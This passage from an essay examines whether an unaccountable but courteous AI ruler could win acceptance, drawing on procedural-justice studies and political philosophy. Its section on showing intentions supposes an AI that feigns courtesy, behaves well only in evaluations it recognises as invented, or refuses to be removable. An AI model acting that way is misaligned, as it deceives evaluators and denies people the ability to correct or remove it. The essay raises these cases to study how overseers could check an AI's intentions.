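chance that speaking changes the decision = chance that the ruler lacks her information × chance that the information would reverse the decision

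To use invented figures, if a resident has a 10 percent chance of telling the ruler something new about a road, and new information has a 20 percent chance of changing its decision, she has a 2 percent chance of changing the decision by informing the ruler. If better records reduce her chance of telling it something new to 0.1 percent, her chance of changing the decision falls to 0.02 percent. The ruler is as willing as before to change its mind for a good reason, but it already knows most of what she could tell it. If it had complete knowledge, she could not influence it by informing it, though it would still have decided differently if the road had been worse.

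So a view can have weight even when voicing it makes no difference. By contrast, a ruler that would have closed the hospital whatever the road was like gave the flooding no weight. Consideration is therefore logically compatible with lack of influence, but this may not satisfy the nurse. She could reply that the ruler considered the flooding but did not consider *her*. "I had already thought of that" can be irritating to hear even when it is true. She would also find it hard to tell the well-informed ruler from the stubborn one, since both thank her for coming and then close the hospital.

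A ruler could also overestimate what it knows about people. It could know from its records how often a road floods and still not know how a woman whose father is dying would weigh keeping him close to home against a better chance of treatment. She may not decide until somebody asks her. If people sometimes work out what they want by talking about it, even a very well-informed ruler would learn something from a hearing, and what she said there would have some influence after all.

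The ruler could avoid part of the problem by listening before it decides, even when it expects to hear nothing new. Skipping a hearing because it seems redundant would probably be a mistake. In *Elaborating Procedural Fairness*, Folger, Cropanzano and colleagues (1996) argue that a design flaw made voice seem to matter little in some earlier studies. They corrected the flaw in three studies of their own and found that people preferred the procedures with the most voice, other things being equal. They add that other factors, such as the decision-maker's role, also affect fairness.

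Much of the benefit of being heard might come from the invitation to speak. *Action or opportunity* reports a laboratory experiment with 100 undergraduates in which the opportunity to speak predicted how fair they thought the procedure was, while speaking did not. A resident who does not attend a hearing might therefore still think better of the ruler for holding it. Either model could explain this, since the invitation recognises her as a member and gives her an option, which she may value as people value insurance they never claim on. But on either model, the invitation could lose its value if she came to see it as an empty gesture.

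### The resident who always loses

Some residents will repeatedly present their case to the ruler and lose. In a 1977 experiment, the psychologist Robert Folger studied how voice, or having a say, changes people's reactions to an unequal share. Ten-year-old boys worked for a reward that another boy, the "manager", divided, and some of them could tell the manager how they wanted it divided. Folger is also associated with the *frustration effect*, in which voice makes people's reactions worse because it repeatedly fails or because the hearing looks rigged. People who never had a hearing may resent the result, but they have not wasted effort or hope on one.

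Another of Folger's ideas, referent cognition theory, suggests how this might happen. As MacCoun summarises it, people are most discontented when they can easily imagine a better outcome and see little justification for the one they got. Preparing for a hearing makes a better outcome easier to imagine. A resident who once vaguely wished the hospital would stay may now have worked out how two midwives could keep the maternity ward open, and she can regret the loss of that specific plan. The ruler can try to justify its decision by explaining it, so the theory does not predict that every loss will embitter her. It predicts more discontent when she finds the explanation weak or has heard one like it several times before.

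The ruler talks to each resident individually, but residents will also compare its replies with one another. MacCoun cites a 1979 study by Folger and three co-authors which found that other people's opinions of an authority's allocation affected how just it seemed. If ten residents raised different objections and all received equally gracious refusals, they might start to think the graciousness was formulaic.

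A run of losses can look rigged even if the ruler is perfectly fair. Suppose a resident starts out 95 percent sure that it is fair, and thinks that a fair ruler would agree with her half the time. A rigged one would always decide against her. The chance of losing five times in a row before a fair ruler is then 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent. By Bayes' rule, which tells her how much to change her mind in the light of new evidence, the probability that the ruler is rigged is now:

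0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5⁵) ≈ 0.63

After only five decisions she has good reason to suspect the ruler. But suppose she knows that her interests are unusual, so a fair ruler would side with her only 20 percent of the time. She would then have about a 33 percent chance (0.8⁵) of losing five times in a row under a fair ruler, and five losses would raise the probability that the ruler is rigged only from 5 to 14 percent. Whether she takes the same record as proof of bias depends on how often she thinks she ought to win, and most people probably think they ought to win fairly often.

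Shapiro and Brett's results suggest that losing may also change what people look for. The instrumental process, which concerns what people can get out of a procedure, helped explain fairness judgments when people lost or compromised, but not when they won. Residents who get what they want may not care much whether they had any influence, but those who keep losing have more reason to notice that they have none. A survey of the whole town could show high acceptance while a minority was becoming increasingly aware that it could neither outvote nor replace the ruler.

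A good deal of evidence indicates that fair procedure helps losers in particular. In *An integrative framework*, Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) reviewed 45 samples and found that fair procedure typically affects people's reactions more when their outcomes are bad. MacCoun also describes research on criminal defendants, in which even people with long prison sentences were more satisfied if they thought the decision-makers were honest and unbiased. The frustration effect is compatible with these findings. A losing resident has the most to gain from believing that the procedure was fair, but each loss may make it harder for another hearing to convince her of that.

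Trust might protect the ruler for a while. MacCoun describes experiments in which voice had a weaker effect when people already knew whether the authority was trustworthy. The psychologists who ran them think people use a hearing as evidence about an authority they are unsure of. If so, a resident who trusts the ruler after years of good decisions needs less reassurance from each hearing and may tolerate a few unfavorable decisions. But a resident who has decided that the ruler is against her also thinks she knows whether to trust it, so another polite hearing may do little to change her mind.

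People also refuse to accept some losses, whoever makes the decision. The psychologist Linda Skitka calls the convictions behind such refusals "moral mandates", and MacCoun reports her finding that people who hold one pay less attention to procedure. In one study, people with independent evidence that a defendant was innocent thought a guilty verdict unfair however fair the trial had been. A resident who believes that every child should be born close to home might react to the closure in the same way. MacCoun doubts how far this goes, because litigants presumably feel strongly about the right verdict in their own cases, and the fairness of the process still affects them.

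According to *High procedural fairness*, fair treatment after a bad outcome is much less likely to improve people's opinion of themselves, and may even lower it. One plausible reason is that people can blame a loss on a biased official, but a fair procedure leaves them nobody else to blame. Someone who loses ten times before a ruler she believes is impartial, attentive and well informed may conclude that her needs do not count for much. She might still accept the ruler but think less of herself, which would be odd under a relational model in which respectful treatment assures people of their worth.

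A persistent minority can lose every vote in a democracy too, and the majority may not listen to it. But its members can look for allies or hope that the next election turns out differently. Under the respectful ruler, they can only hope to persuade it. The ruler could encourage them by pointing to times when a resident's testimony changed its mind, such as when it kept a clinic open after someone told it about a flooded road. But as its information improves, testimony will change its mind less often, and it will have fewer recent examples to offer.

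## Showing neutrality and good intentions without being accountable

The less often a hearing changes the ruler's mind, the more residents have to judge the ruler by other evidence. A resident may doubt that a machine's courtesy shows anything about her standing in the town. She could still believe that the ruler is neutral and means well, since those are facts about the ruler rather than about her. But she needs some way to find out whether they are true, and she cannot compel the ruler to help her.

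### What a resident can check for herself

People judge whether an authority is neutral by looking for consistency, accurate facts, an absence of bias, and reasons. *Artificial Intelligence Can’t Be Charmed* (Claudy, Aquino and Graso, 2022) takes the first three from Leventhal's criteria for a fair procedure, which also require it to be correctable, ethical and representative of the people it affects.

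A resident can check some of this without any power over the ruler. She can look up what it did with another town's hospital the year before to see whether it is consistent, and she can test its accuracy by timing the drive to the larger hospital in January. These checks work only if the ruler doesn't control the facts they depend on. If it keeps the only records of the other town's case, she is only comparing its decision with its own account of an earlier one.

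Bias is harder to check, because a single decision rarely reveals it. Suppose the ruler approves 50 percent of building permit applications on the north side of town and 40 percent of equally good ones on the south side. A standard statistical test would need nearly 400 applications from each side to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The town might receive that many in a few years, but it will never close enough hospitals to test those decisions the same way. Residents can therefore check neutrality best in small, routine decisions, and a ruler that was fair about permits but biased about hospitals could pass every test they had enough data to run.

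Reasons help because residents can use them to compare the ruler's decisions. If the ruler closes a resident's hospital because a larger one within forty minutes would save more lives, it should close other hospitals in the same position. But a ruler with a hidden preference could pick whichever respectable reason suited it, citing lives saved in one town and access to maternity care in the next. A ruler can also apply an unfair rule consistently. For example, a rule that counts only lives saved may always go against thinly populated towns.

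The ruler may not meet Leventhal's criterion of correctability. It can correct itself, as when it redoes its estimate after the nurse mentions the flooded road. But if correctability means that somebody *else* can fix a mistake, the ruler fails the criterion by definition. Leventhal's criteria would then already require a little accountability, and no amount of even-handedness would make up for its absence.

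The ruler also has to be consistent about whom it hears. Van Prooijen, Van den Bos and colleagues (2006), in *How do people react to negative procedures?*, ran an experiment in which some participants could not give an opinion while another participant could. They reacted worst when that other participant and the experimenter both belonged to a different group from theirs, which made bias seem likely. A ruler that skipped the south side's hearing because it thought it knew what people there would say might look partial even if it was right.

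### People who call a machine impartial and choose a human

In their first study, Claudy and colleagues asked about 120 people to imagine applying for a job at two companies, one where an experienced human-resources manager would decide and one where an AI would. On average, participants rated the AI as more impartial, at 4.18 on a scale from −10 (the human is more impartial) to +10 (the AI is more impartial). Yet 76.7 percent wanted the human to decide about them.

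Participants also thought that the human would give them a better chance of getting the job. One explained that "the machine doesn't take into account my charm". The relational model has trouble explaining this answer, since the person saw the sign of neutrality and didn't want it. The control model fits better, although charm is a less respectable kind of influence than the evidence Thibaut and Walker wanted litigants to control. But this is one person's explanation, and the study did not test whether most participants chose the human because they hoped to influence the decision.

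Two further studies varied what people believed about the human.

| What participants imagined | Share choosing the AI |
|---|---|
| Hiring, with no mention of bias (first study) | 23% |
| A human biased in their favour (second study) | 37% |
| A human biased in an unknown direction (second study) | 63% |
| A human biased against them (second study) | 81% |
| A job interview when their profession respects them (third study) | 19% |
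| A job interview when their profession looks down on them (third study) | 41% |

The second study asked 369 participants about hiring, layoffs, university admissions and loans. The researchers asked which procedure people would prefer if they wanted to secure the job, the place or the loan. That wording encourages a self-interested answer, so the 63 percent who chose a human biased in their favour may not have thought the choice fair. It's more surprising that 37 percent turned down a decision-maker who would have favoured them.

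Claudy and colleagues conclude that the preference for humans reverses once people have possible human bias in mind. In their third study, however, the preference only weakened, and 59 percent of those who imagined that their profession looked down on them still wanted a human interviewer. People in this group also felt less qualified than the others, so some may have chosen the AI for reasons unrelated to bias, such as embarrassment.

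The results suggest that neutrality appeals most to people who expect to lose out without it. A family from a street that the old council neglected has good reason to welcome an impartial ruler, while a builder who used to have lunch with the mayor has good reason to prefer the mayor. The relational model treats neutrality as something everyone wants from an authority, but for the builder it also means losing influence.

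Claudy and colleagues note that they asked participants only about the AI, and that trust in its impartiality may depend on trust in whoever calibrated it. They also told participants in the second study that the program ignored demographic characteristics, but nobody can settle whether the town's AI is impartial just by saying so.

### An algorithm that people chose

*Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024) found the opposite preference in an experiment with real money. The 212 participants were nearly all students. Most earned tokens through luck (a coin toss), effort (counting zeros in a grid) and talent (a puzzle from an intelligence test). The researchers then paired the participants, and each person chose whether a human or an algorithm should redistribute the pair's tokens.

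The human was an anonymous participant who was paid a flat fee and told to decide fairly. The algorithm imitated the answers of 506 people who had been surveyed about what was fair. For example, if one player had earned 100 tokens by effort and the other none, 76 percent of those surveyed would have left the tokens alone, so the algorithm did the same with a probability of 76 percent.

Players chose the algorithm over a human decision-maker 63 percent of the time. To test whether they did so because they feared bias from humans, Chugunova and Luhan had everyone pick a favourite from two paintings, a trivial choice that is known to make people favour those who share their taste. In some sessions, players and human decision-makers could see one another's picks. Players then chose the algorithm 64 percent of the time, and it hardly mattered whether the human shared their taste or the other player's.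 So fear of bias does not seem to explain the preference.

Participants nevertheless rated a human's decision about a quarter of a point higher for both fairness and satisfaction, on seven-point scales, when Chugunova and Luhan held the redistribution constant. In an alternative analysis, the fairness gap shrank to about an eighth of a point, which could easily be chance.

Consistency affected fairness ratings far more than whether a human or an algorithm made the decision. Some redistributions followed no recognised principle of fairness. For instance, they shared out what people had earned through effort but let them keep what they had won by luck. These decisions scored 1.38 points lower for fairness, whoever made them. The algorithm decided about each kind of token separately and was inconsistent in 13 percent of cases, compared with 3 percent for the humans. That 10-percentage-point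 difference alone would have lowered its average rating by about 0.14 points, on top of the quarter-point it lost for being an algorithm. On these figures, a perfectly consistent algorithm would score more than a point higher than an inconsistent human.

Participants did not rate a decision lower for departing from their own idea of fairness, as long as it followed *some* principle consistently. They needed no power over the decision-maker to spot an inconsistency, because they could see who had ended up with which tokens. A ruler that residents could not control might therefore satisfy many of them by publishing its principles and keeping to them, even if they would have chosen different ones.

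Seeing one another's paintings lowered ratings of fairness by about a third of a point, although Chugunova and Luhan found no sign that the human decision-makers favoured anyone. Knowing that an authority could be biased may therefore be enough to make its decisions seem less fair. But the drop was averaged over decisions by both the humans and the algorithm, so it might instead reflect a general unease about being sorted into groups.

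In further sessions, the researchers assigned the decision-maker instead of letting people choose, and ratings of fairness and satisfaction stayed about the same. That counts a little against the idea that people resent a decision-maker they had no part in choosing, although the average participant earned under nine euros and would never meet the decision-maker again.

Most people chose a human in the hiring study and an algorithm in the redistribution study, and they may prefer a machine when they have no chance of influencing the human either. In the hiring study, the decision-maker judged the applicant as a person, and a human might be open to persuasion. In the redistribution study, the human saw only token totals and perhaps a choice of painting, so participants had no way to win them over. The algorithm also drew on the opinions of hundreds of people, while the human was one stranger.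 People who chose the algorithm may have preferred public opinion to one person's judgment, and a ruler that followed its own view of fairness would not be following public opinion.

### When people rely on procedure to judge intentions

A resident can partly check neutrality by comparing decisions, but trustworthiness concerns motive, which she cannot observe. Van den Bos argues in *Trust in Social Institutions* that people use fair treatment as a proxy for trustworthiness. Learning whether an authority means well takes long experience, but people can form an impression of how fairly it treats people after a few encounters. Psychologists call this account fairness heuristic theory.

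The theory's best-known support is the finding, mentioned earlier, that letting people voice their opinions does less to make a procedure seem fair once they know whether they can trust the authority. *Trust in authorities as a boundary condition to procedural fairness effects* attributes this finding to experiments that Kees van den Bos, Henk Wilke and Allan Lind published in 1998.

If residents know that the respectful ruler is benevolent, hearings should therefore add little to their acceptance of it. Hearings should matter a great deal when residents don't know this, but only as a substitute for evidence they lack, and a malevolent ruler could hold the same hearings.

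*When Advisors' True Intentions Are in Question* (Mackinger, Jonas and Mühlberger, 2017) reports a similar pattern among 233 bank customers surveyed in late 2009, when many Europeans had reason to doubt that their financial advisers were acting in their interest. Customers who felt sure of both their adviser and their investment intended to keep using the adviser whether or not they felt fairly treated. Customers who were unsure of either were more willing to continue if they felt fairly treated.

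Fair treatment did not fully make up for the doubt. At every level of fairness, customers who were unsure of the adviser's intentions were less willing to continue than those who were sure. Doubt about the adviser was also associated with a larger drop in willingness than doubt about the investment. The survey cannot establish causation. Fairness and doubt are also hard to separate, because the people who thought their adviser fair were mostly the same people who trusted the adviser's intentions (the correlation between fairness and doubt was −.77).

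Other research casts doubt on the claim that hearings add little under a trusted ruler. *The effects of trust in authority and procedural fairness on cooperation* (de Cremer and Tyler, 2007) reports four studies in which fair procedure increased cooperation mainly when people trusted the authority. They argue that a fair procedure matters less when it comes from somebody untrustworthy. Both this finding and the 1998 result could be right, because the 1998 result concerned how fair people thought a procedure was, while de Cremer and Tyler measured cooperation. A resident who trusts the ruler might think it fair without a hearing, but still be more willing to cooperate with it after having one.

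Trust also seems to change what people notice. Across three studies, Bianchi, Brockner and colleagues found that people who trusted an authority reacted especially badly when a poor outcome came with an unfair procedure, while people who distrusted it reacted especially well when a good outcome came with a fair one. Both groups responded most strongly to what they didn't expect. A trusted ruler that closed the hospital without a hearing might therefore cause more anger than a distrusted one. On this evidence, hearings are worth holding even if they no longer raise anyone's opinion of the ruler, because skipping them could do a lot of damage.

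The ruler's power may also change how much fair procedure matters to people, but studies differ on the direction. Van Prooijen, Van den Bos and Wilke (2007), in *Procedural justice in authority relations*, found in two experiments that voice had less effect on people who depended heavily on the authority's decisions, whether they spoke before or after the decision. They suggest that such people assume the authority may not consider their views. But van Dijke, de Cremer and Mayer (2010), in *The Role of Authority Power in Explaining Procedural Fairness*, report that fair procedure in general has stronger effects when the authority is powerful, and that it works by increasing trust.

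Perhaps people watch a powerful authority closely for signs of fairness but discount those that require no sacrifice from it. If so, residents would learn more from the ruler's even-handedness than from its invitation to speak, and the hearing would least convince those with the most at stake, such as the dialysis patients.

### How much courtesy proves

Using fair treatment as a proxy makes sense if authorities that mean badly tend to treat people badly. Suppose a resident is 90 percent sure that an official means well. A well-meaning official always gives her a courteous hearing, and an ill-meaning one does so half the time. After a courteous hearing, she should be about 95 percent sure:

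0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.10 × 0.5) ≈ 0.95

Human officials do give themselves away like this, because patience is tiring and contempt is hard to hide for long. An AI might not have these difficulties. If an ill-meaning AI would still be courteous 95 percent of the time, a courteous hearing should raise her confidence only from 90 to 90.5 percent. People who judge such an AI the way they have learned to judge human officials would be much surer of it than they should be.

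More hearings would give the town little new evidence of the AI's intentions. Van den Bos notes that people judge institutions by the individuals who represent them, such as judges and civil servants. If forty clerks in an office are all fair, that is evidence about how the office chooses and supervises its staff. But ten thousand courteous hearings conducted by one AI all come from the same system, so the last few thousand add almost no evidence.

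### What could show an AI's intentions

The most obvious evidence of the ruler's good intentions is its track record. If 300 of its decisions have all turned out well, then by a statistical rule of thumb its rate of bad decisions is likely at most 1 percent (3 divided by 300). But the rule assumes that future decisions will resemble past ones, and a ruler that meant to betray the town only once, over something important, would have a perfect record until it did. The town also has to know that the decisions turned out well, and it may have only the ruler's own figures for how many lives the larger hospital saved.

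A ruler's record reflects its ability as well as its intentions. A ruler that cared nothing for the town could still make good decisions for as long as its own aims required a healthy population.

Outside evaluation could fill some gaps. Evaluators might present the AI with invented towns, including some where it could gain by sacrificing the residents, and see what it does. According to Mackinger and colleagues, a self-interested adviser can conceal from a client work left undone, information withheld, and the adviser's real intentions. Evaluators with their own access to the records could uncover the first two. Intentions would be harder to uncover, because an AI that could tell an invented town from a real one could behave well only in the invented ones.

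Evaluators must also be independent. If the ruler can dismiss them or close the archives, the town learns only what the ruler allows. Most residents could not follow a technical evaluation, so they would have to decide whether to trust the evaluators, probably by the same rough signs of fairness they use for everyone else. The advantage is that they could replace an evaluator they stopped trusting.

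Inspecting the AI's reasoning looks more promising, since nobody can read a human minister's thoughts. If the ruler wrote out its deliberations before closing the hospital, inspectors could look for motives it had not mentioned at the hearing. They would first have to establish that the written reasoning produced the decision, which they could test by altering that reasoning. For example, they could run a copy of the ruler, delete the flooded road from its working, and have it finish the estimate. If the ambulance times didn't change, the written remarks about flooding did not determine them. Even if the times did change, the AI might have considered something it never wrote down.

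All of this requires access to the ruler but not power over it. A town could have records, evaluators and inspectors and still be unable to reverse any of the ruler's decisions. The town might then discover that the ruler meant it harm and be unable to do anything about it.

### Whether accountability is the best evidence

A critic might reply that people already have a better way to judge an authority's intentions: whether it will let them remove it. An ill-meaning ruler has much more to fear from being removable than a well-meaning one, so a ruler's willingness to answer to the town would give residents evidence of its intentions that politeness cannot.

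Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80 percent of well-meaning rulers would agree to be removable and only 10 percent of ill-meaning ones would. A resident who is 90 percent sure that the ruler means well should become almost 99 percent sure if it agrees. If it refuses, her confidence should fall to about 67 percent. On this argument, a respectful ruler's refusal to be removable is evidence against its good intentions, however courteous its hearings are.

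The argument assumes that the ruler had a choice. If its designers made it irremovable and it cannot change that, its position is evidence of the designers' intentions rather than its own. A benevolent ruler might also refuse to let the town remove it because it expected to be dismissed by mistake after one unpopular closure. The more common such rulers are, the weaker a refusal is as evidence of bad intentions. Agreement is also weak evidence of good intentions if an ill-meaning ruler could agree and then rig the vote.

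Accountability can also make good behaviour weaker evidence of good intentions, because a ruler who can be removed has more reason to pretend to care. Suppose a mayor who doesn't care about the town would still save a popular clinic 90 percent of the time, because she wants to win the next election, while an indifferent ruler that nobody can remove would save it only 30 percent of the time. Suppose also that anyone who cares would save the clinic. If a resident starts out 50 percent sure that each of them cares and the clinic stays open, the resident should become 53 percent sure that the mayor cares and 77 percent sure that the ruler does.

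This is the best argument I can construct for learning about an authority's motives without accountability, but it has a serious weakness. A ruler that can't be removed may still want people's cooperation, which gives it a reason to seem kind. The town also has to decide whether to install the ruler based on its earlier behavior, when people could still reject it and it had a strong reason to behave well. Its behavior after taking power would reveal more about its motives, but by then the town could no longer act on what it learned.

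## Whether having no say is itself a sign of low standing

Residents can treat the ruler's refusal to be removable as evidence of its intentions, and perhaps also of what it thinks of them. The relational model holds that people value procedure because it shows their standing. If that is right, and a community shows who its full members are by giving them a share in its decisions, then a ruler that withholds that share insults people, however politely it listens. This objection relies on the relational model's own account of what people want, so it is a problem for anyone who hoped to defend the ruler with that model.

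### The vote as a mark of membership

The political theorist Judith Shklar argued in *American Citizenship* (1991) that Americans valued the vote largely as a mark of standing. She traced this to slavery, because in a country where some people were slaves, a free man without a vote was uncomfortably close to being a slave. Groups without the vote fought for it for generations, yet many of the people who won it then seldom used it. Shklar's account helps explain this, since people gained standing by having the right and using it added little.

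The philosopher John Rawls made a related argument in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He thought self-respect was perhaps the most important good that a society's institutions affect. It includes a person's sense that her plans are worth pursuing and her confidence that she can carry them out. In a just society, Rawls thought, people would base their self-respect on publicly having the same fundamental rights as everyone else, including political ones, rather than on their incomes. He thought that having lesser political rights would publicly mark a person as inferior.

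Before the ruler came, the night cleaner's vote counted as much as the chief surgeon's. Now the ruler listens to both with equal care. But people also listen carefully to guests, patients and children. A good host asks his guests what they would like for dinner but doesn't let them vote on selling the house. So being listened to can't by itself show the cleaner that she is a full member of the town, because people who aren't full members are listened to as well.

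If this is right, even a town that cared nothing for control itself would not fully accept the ruler. In the earlier sum, c would be 0 for such a town, because control has no weight of its own. If k is 1, so that the ruler's respect counts in full, standing has a weight of 0.4, and having no vote halves S, then acceptance still falls short by 0.20.

### A town where nobody has a vote

A defender of the ruler can use Shklar's history too. On her account, the vote marked standing because some people had it and others didn't. Under the ruler, neither the surgeon nor the cleaner has a vote, so lacking one doesn't rank either below the other. Rawls's worry about lesser rights is also mainly about some citizens having less than others.

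Viehoff gives the most detailed support for this reply in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority*, which asks why people should obey a democratic law they think mistaken. He starts from friendships and marriages between equals, in which people don't use their greater wealth or strength to get their way. When they disagree but have to settle on one plan, they can do so without either subjecting the other if they follow a procedure over which neither has more control. Democracy is such a procedure for fellow citizens. Viehoff thinks it has authority because nobody has more say than anybody else, and that it isn't essential for each person to have some say. He accepts that a coin toss could have the same kind of authority, as could an impartial arbitrator, whose power over two disputants doesn't make either of them the other's inferior.

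The philosopher Niko Kolodny also defends democracy as a matter of social equality. In *Rule Over None II*, Kolodny (2014) argues that democracy is valuable because it helps people live together without some being set above others. He denies that it is justified by giving people what they want, making them self-governing or letting them take part in worthwhile civic activities. By the standard of social equality, the town might do better under the ruler than under a mayor, since a mayor has much more power than a cleaner even if she can vote against him.

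The reply works only if no human has special control over the ruler. If ten engineers could rewrite its goals, they would be the superiors of everyone else in town. The same is true of the power to switch it off, unless everyone shared it. A ruler beyond human control is dangerous if it turns out to be bad, but nobody can use it to dominate their neighbours.

Excluding everyone equally could still imply a low opinion of everyone. Parents love their children and listen to them, but the parents make the decisions. Two siblings under the same rules are equals, but neither has the standing of an adult. Residents who can never overrule the ruler might feel that it treats the whole town like children, and knowing that the surgeon is treated the same way would be little comfort. Rawls gives some support to this complaint, because he also thought that self-government strengthens ordinary citizens'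 sense of their own worth and political competence. A town where everyone has equally little power gets none of that benefit.

Sparks and Jayaram think that theories like these have trouble explaining what is wrong with rule by automation. The theories focus more on removing objectionable relations between people than on promoting valuable ones. If residents used to run the town together and now each deal separately with the ruler, they may have lost something even though nobody has gained power over anybody else.

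### Whether a machine can be a superior

Whether the ruler itself counts as a superior depends partly on whether it belongs to the community it rules. Viehoff describes a married couple who both want to live a Christian life. One of them, a church deacon, knows much more than the other about how to do that. If the deacon made every important decision, they would come closer to living that way, but they would no longer be equals. If the ruler belongs to the community as a spouse belongs to a marriage, then the people it rules are not its equals, however wise and kind it is.

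The ruler's claim to authority seems stronger if it is an outside arbitrator, since Viehoff holds that an arbitrator is not part of the relationship she keeps equal. But his argument supports an arbitrator's authority only when the people she decides for disagree. Suppose everyone in the town, including those whose lives the closure might save, wants to keep the small hospital. The ruler would then have no dispute to settle, and if it closed the hospital anyway, it would be acting like a parent, whose decisions bind the children even when they agree with one another. It would need some other claim to authority, such as being right.

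The outsider role causes trouble for the relational model as well. The ruler's respect is supposed to matter because it represents the community, and Ståhl et al. (2008), in *Reactions to outgroup authorities' decisions*, cite several studies in which procedural fairness had only a modest influence on reactions to an authority from another group. People seemed to respond mainly to how favourable its decisions were. So the ruler faces a dilemma. If it is one of the community, it is a member with far more power than the rest. If it is an outsider, residents may not care much about its courtesy. (Whether a machine could represent a community at all is a further problem.)

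An AI ruler's respect for people might still count as the community's respect, since a community can appoint an outsider to act in its name. A town whose families were feuding could bring in a judge from elsewhere, and she would then treat people with courtesy on the town's behalf. But the town could also dismiss her. If one generation appointed a ruler permanently, its grandchildren would not have chosen the ruler and could not remove it, so they would lack the townspeople's reason to think of the ruler as theirs.

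Alternatively, the ruler may be more like an institution than a person. In *Replies*, Kolodny considers whether people can complain of inferiority when impersonal material and symbolic frameworks shape their society. He thinks some can, and describes two remedies. People could have equal influence over the frameworks, or the frameworks could change so that they give nobody greater power, authority or unmerited regard than others. The respectful ruler doesn't provide the first remedy, unless equally little influence is enough, but it could provide the second.

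Some of the disagreement depends on whether an AI ruler counts as somebody. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) contrasts the republican ideal of non-domination, discussed in a later section, with a rival ideal of "having no other individual as master". A traffic light is nobody's master, even though drivers obey it and can't argue with it. But the respectful ruler listens to people, gives reasons and remembers what they said. The relational model requires residents to respond to it as they would to a person. If they do, they have as much reason to feel inferior to it as to feel respected by it.

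### When one person can speak and another can't

*Injustice for All or Just for Me?* (van Prooijen, Ståhl and colleagues, 2012) reports two experiments that help to separate the effect of being denied a say from the effect of being denied one when someone else has it. The researchers varied whether participants could voice an opinion and, independently, whether another person could.

In the first experiment, 138 students in Sweden imagined competing with a colleague for an important client. Management heard both, one or neither of them before choosing. In the second, 97 people in Amsterdam did a counting task, and an experimenter was then to divide lottery tickets between each of them and a fictitious partner. Participants rated how fair the procedure was and how satisfied they were with it, and the researchers combined these ratings into a seven-point scale.

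| Who could speak | Imagined competition for a client | Division of lottery tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 5.51 | 5.57 |
| Only the participant | 3.62 | 5.11 |
| Neither | 2.95 | 3.68 |
| Only the other person | 1.53 | 2.29 |

Participants minded exclusion much less when they shared it. In both experiments, ratings were about 1.4 points higher when neither person could speak than when only the other person could. That supports the equal-exclusion reply, but it is far from a complete defence. Compared with letting both people speak, silencing only the participant lowered ratings by 3.98 points in the first experiment and 3.28 in the second, while silencing both lowered them by 2.56 and 1.89. The drop under equal exclusion was therefore still 58 to 64 percent as large.

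The remaining damage could have several causes. Participants may have felt insulted regardless of how the other person fared, or minded losing a chance to influence the result. They may also have disliked the power of the person in charge, since both experiments put a human, a manager or the experimenter, above the two people competing. With an AI in charge, the damage from that dislike might disappear or get worse.

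Ratings also varied with how participants preferred to share points between themselves and someone else. Those who favoured equal or jointly beneficial splits rated shared exclusion 3.33 in the first experiment and 4.17 in the second, while those who put themselves first rated it 2.51 and 3.49. The reply should therefore be better received in a town of egalitarians than in a town of people who care mostly about their own treatment.

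These results concern voice, which the respectful ruler gives to everyone, so the top row of the table is the closest to its hearings. Ratings in that row are high even though nobody had a vote on the client or the tickets. Evidently people can lack decision control without taking it as an insult. But employees don't normally expect to vote on who gets a client, whereas people in a town that used to hold elections would notice that they no longer had a vote.

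The reason for an exclusion probably matters too. In the second experiment of Van Prooijen and colleagues' 2006 study of biased authorities, the experimenter expressed an attitude that favoured the other participant. People reacted worst to this favouritism, but only if they had no chance to speak. A ruler that excludes everybody avoids one source of suspicion, because it can't be denying one group a vote to help another.

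It may also matter whether anyone mentions the exclusion. Experimenters can deny people voice by telling them that they may not speak or by saying nothing about speaking. An open refusal is clear evidence of how the authority regards a person. Silence is harder to interpret, so fairness heuristic theory implies that people who meet it will rely more on whether they got a fair result. Residents of a new town who had never discussed elections might judge the ruler mostly by how its decisions turned out. If a ruler abolished a town's elections by decree, the residents would have clearer evidence of how it regarded them.

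The Dutch and Swedish results don't show that open refusal is worse. In Amsterdam, a computer message bluntly told people that they could not give an opinion, while the Swedish students read that management was short of time and that they were away on business. Shared exclusion still scored higher in Amsterdam. But the comparison is weak evidence, because the stakes were a few lottery tickets in Amsterdam and a career in the Swedish experiment, and the two experiments worded their questions differently.

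### Swiss citizens and their foreign neighbours

Laboratory participants go without a chance to speak for only a few minutes. Frey and Stutzer (2004), in *Beyond Outcomes*, studied the value of a lasting right to take part in politics, using a survey of more than 6,000 residents of Switzerland from 1992 to 1994. Respondents rated their satisfaction with their lives on a ten-point scale.

Switzerland suits the question because its 26 cantons differ in how easily citizens can force a vote on a law or on public spending. Frey and Stutzer scored each canton's rights from 1 (weak) to 6 (strong), based on factors such as how many signatures a campaign needs and how long it has to collect them. Foreign residents can't vote but live with the results. So if stronger rights make citizens happier only by producing better government, foreigners should benefit about as much, and any extra gain for citizens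 would come from having the right itself.

| Average life satisfaction | Weak rights | Strong rights | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss citizens | 8.18 | 8.40 | +0.23 |
| Foreign residents | 7.63 | 7.60 | −0.02 |

On these figures, the extra gain for citizens is 0.25 points. Frey and Stutzer then adjusted for age, health, income, language region and other characteristics, and estimated that about two thirds of the benefit of stronger rights came from having the rights and one third from better outcomes. Moving from Geneva, which had the weakest rights, to Basel-Landschaft, which had the strongest, would raise a citizen's chance of being completely satisfied by about 9 percentage points through the value of the rights alone. Being in the top income group rather than the bottom one was associated with a rise of 6.5 percentage points.

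Actual participation seemed to matter less. Life satisfaction had no clear connection with turnout or, in most of the analysis, with the number of ballots a canton held. This fits Shklar's observation that people can value the vote and seldom use it. It also suggests that a ruler may not be able to make up for the missing vote by having residents take part in many hearings.

The estimate is uncertain, though. In the main analysis, the difference between citizens and foreigners was 1.75 times its standard error, a little short of the usual threshold of about 2, so the plausible range includes no difference. The ratio passed the threshold when Frey and Stutzer added measures of actual participation.

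The comparison also assumes that stronger rights don't produce policies that favour citizens over foreigners. Frey and Stutzer defend this assumption by arguing that federal law sets most of the economic restrictions on foreigners. But if voters in cantons with stronger rights spent more on things that mainly citizens use, part of the citizens' extra satisfaction would come from outcomes.

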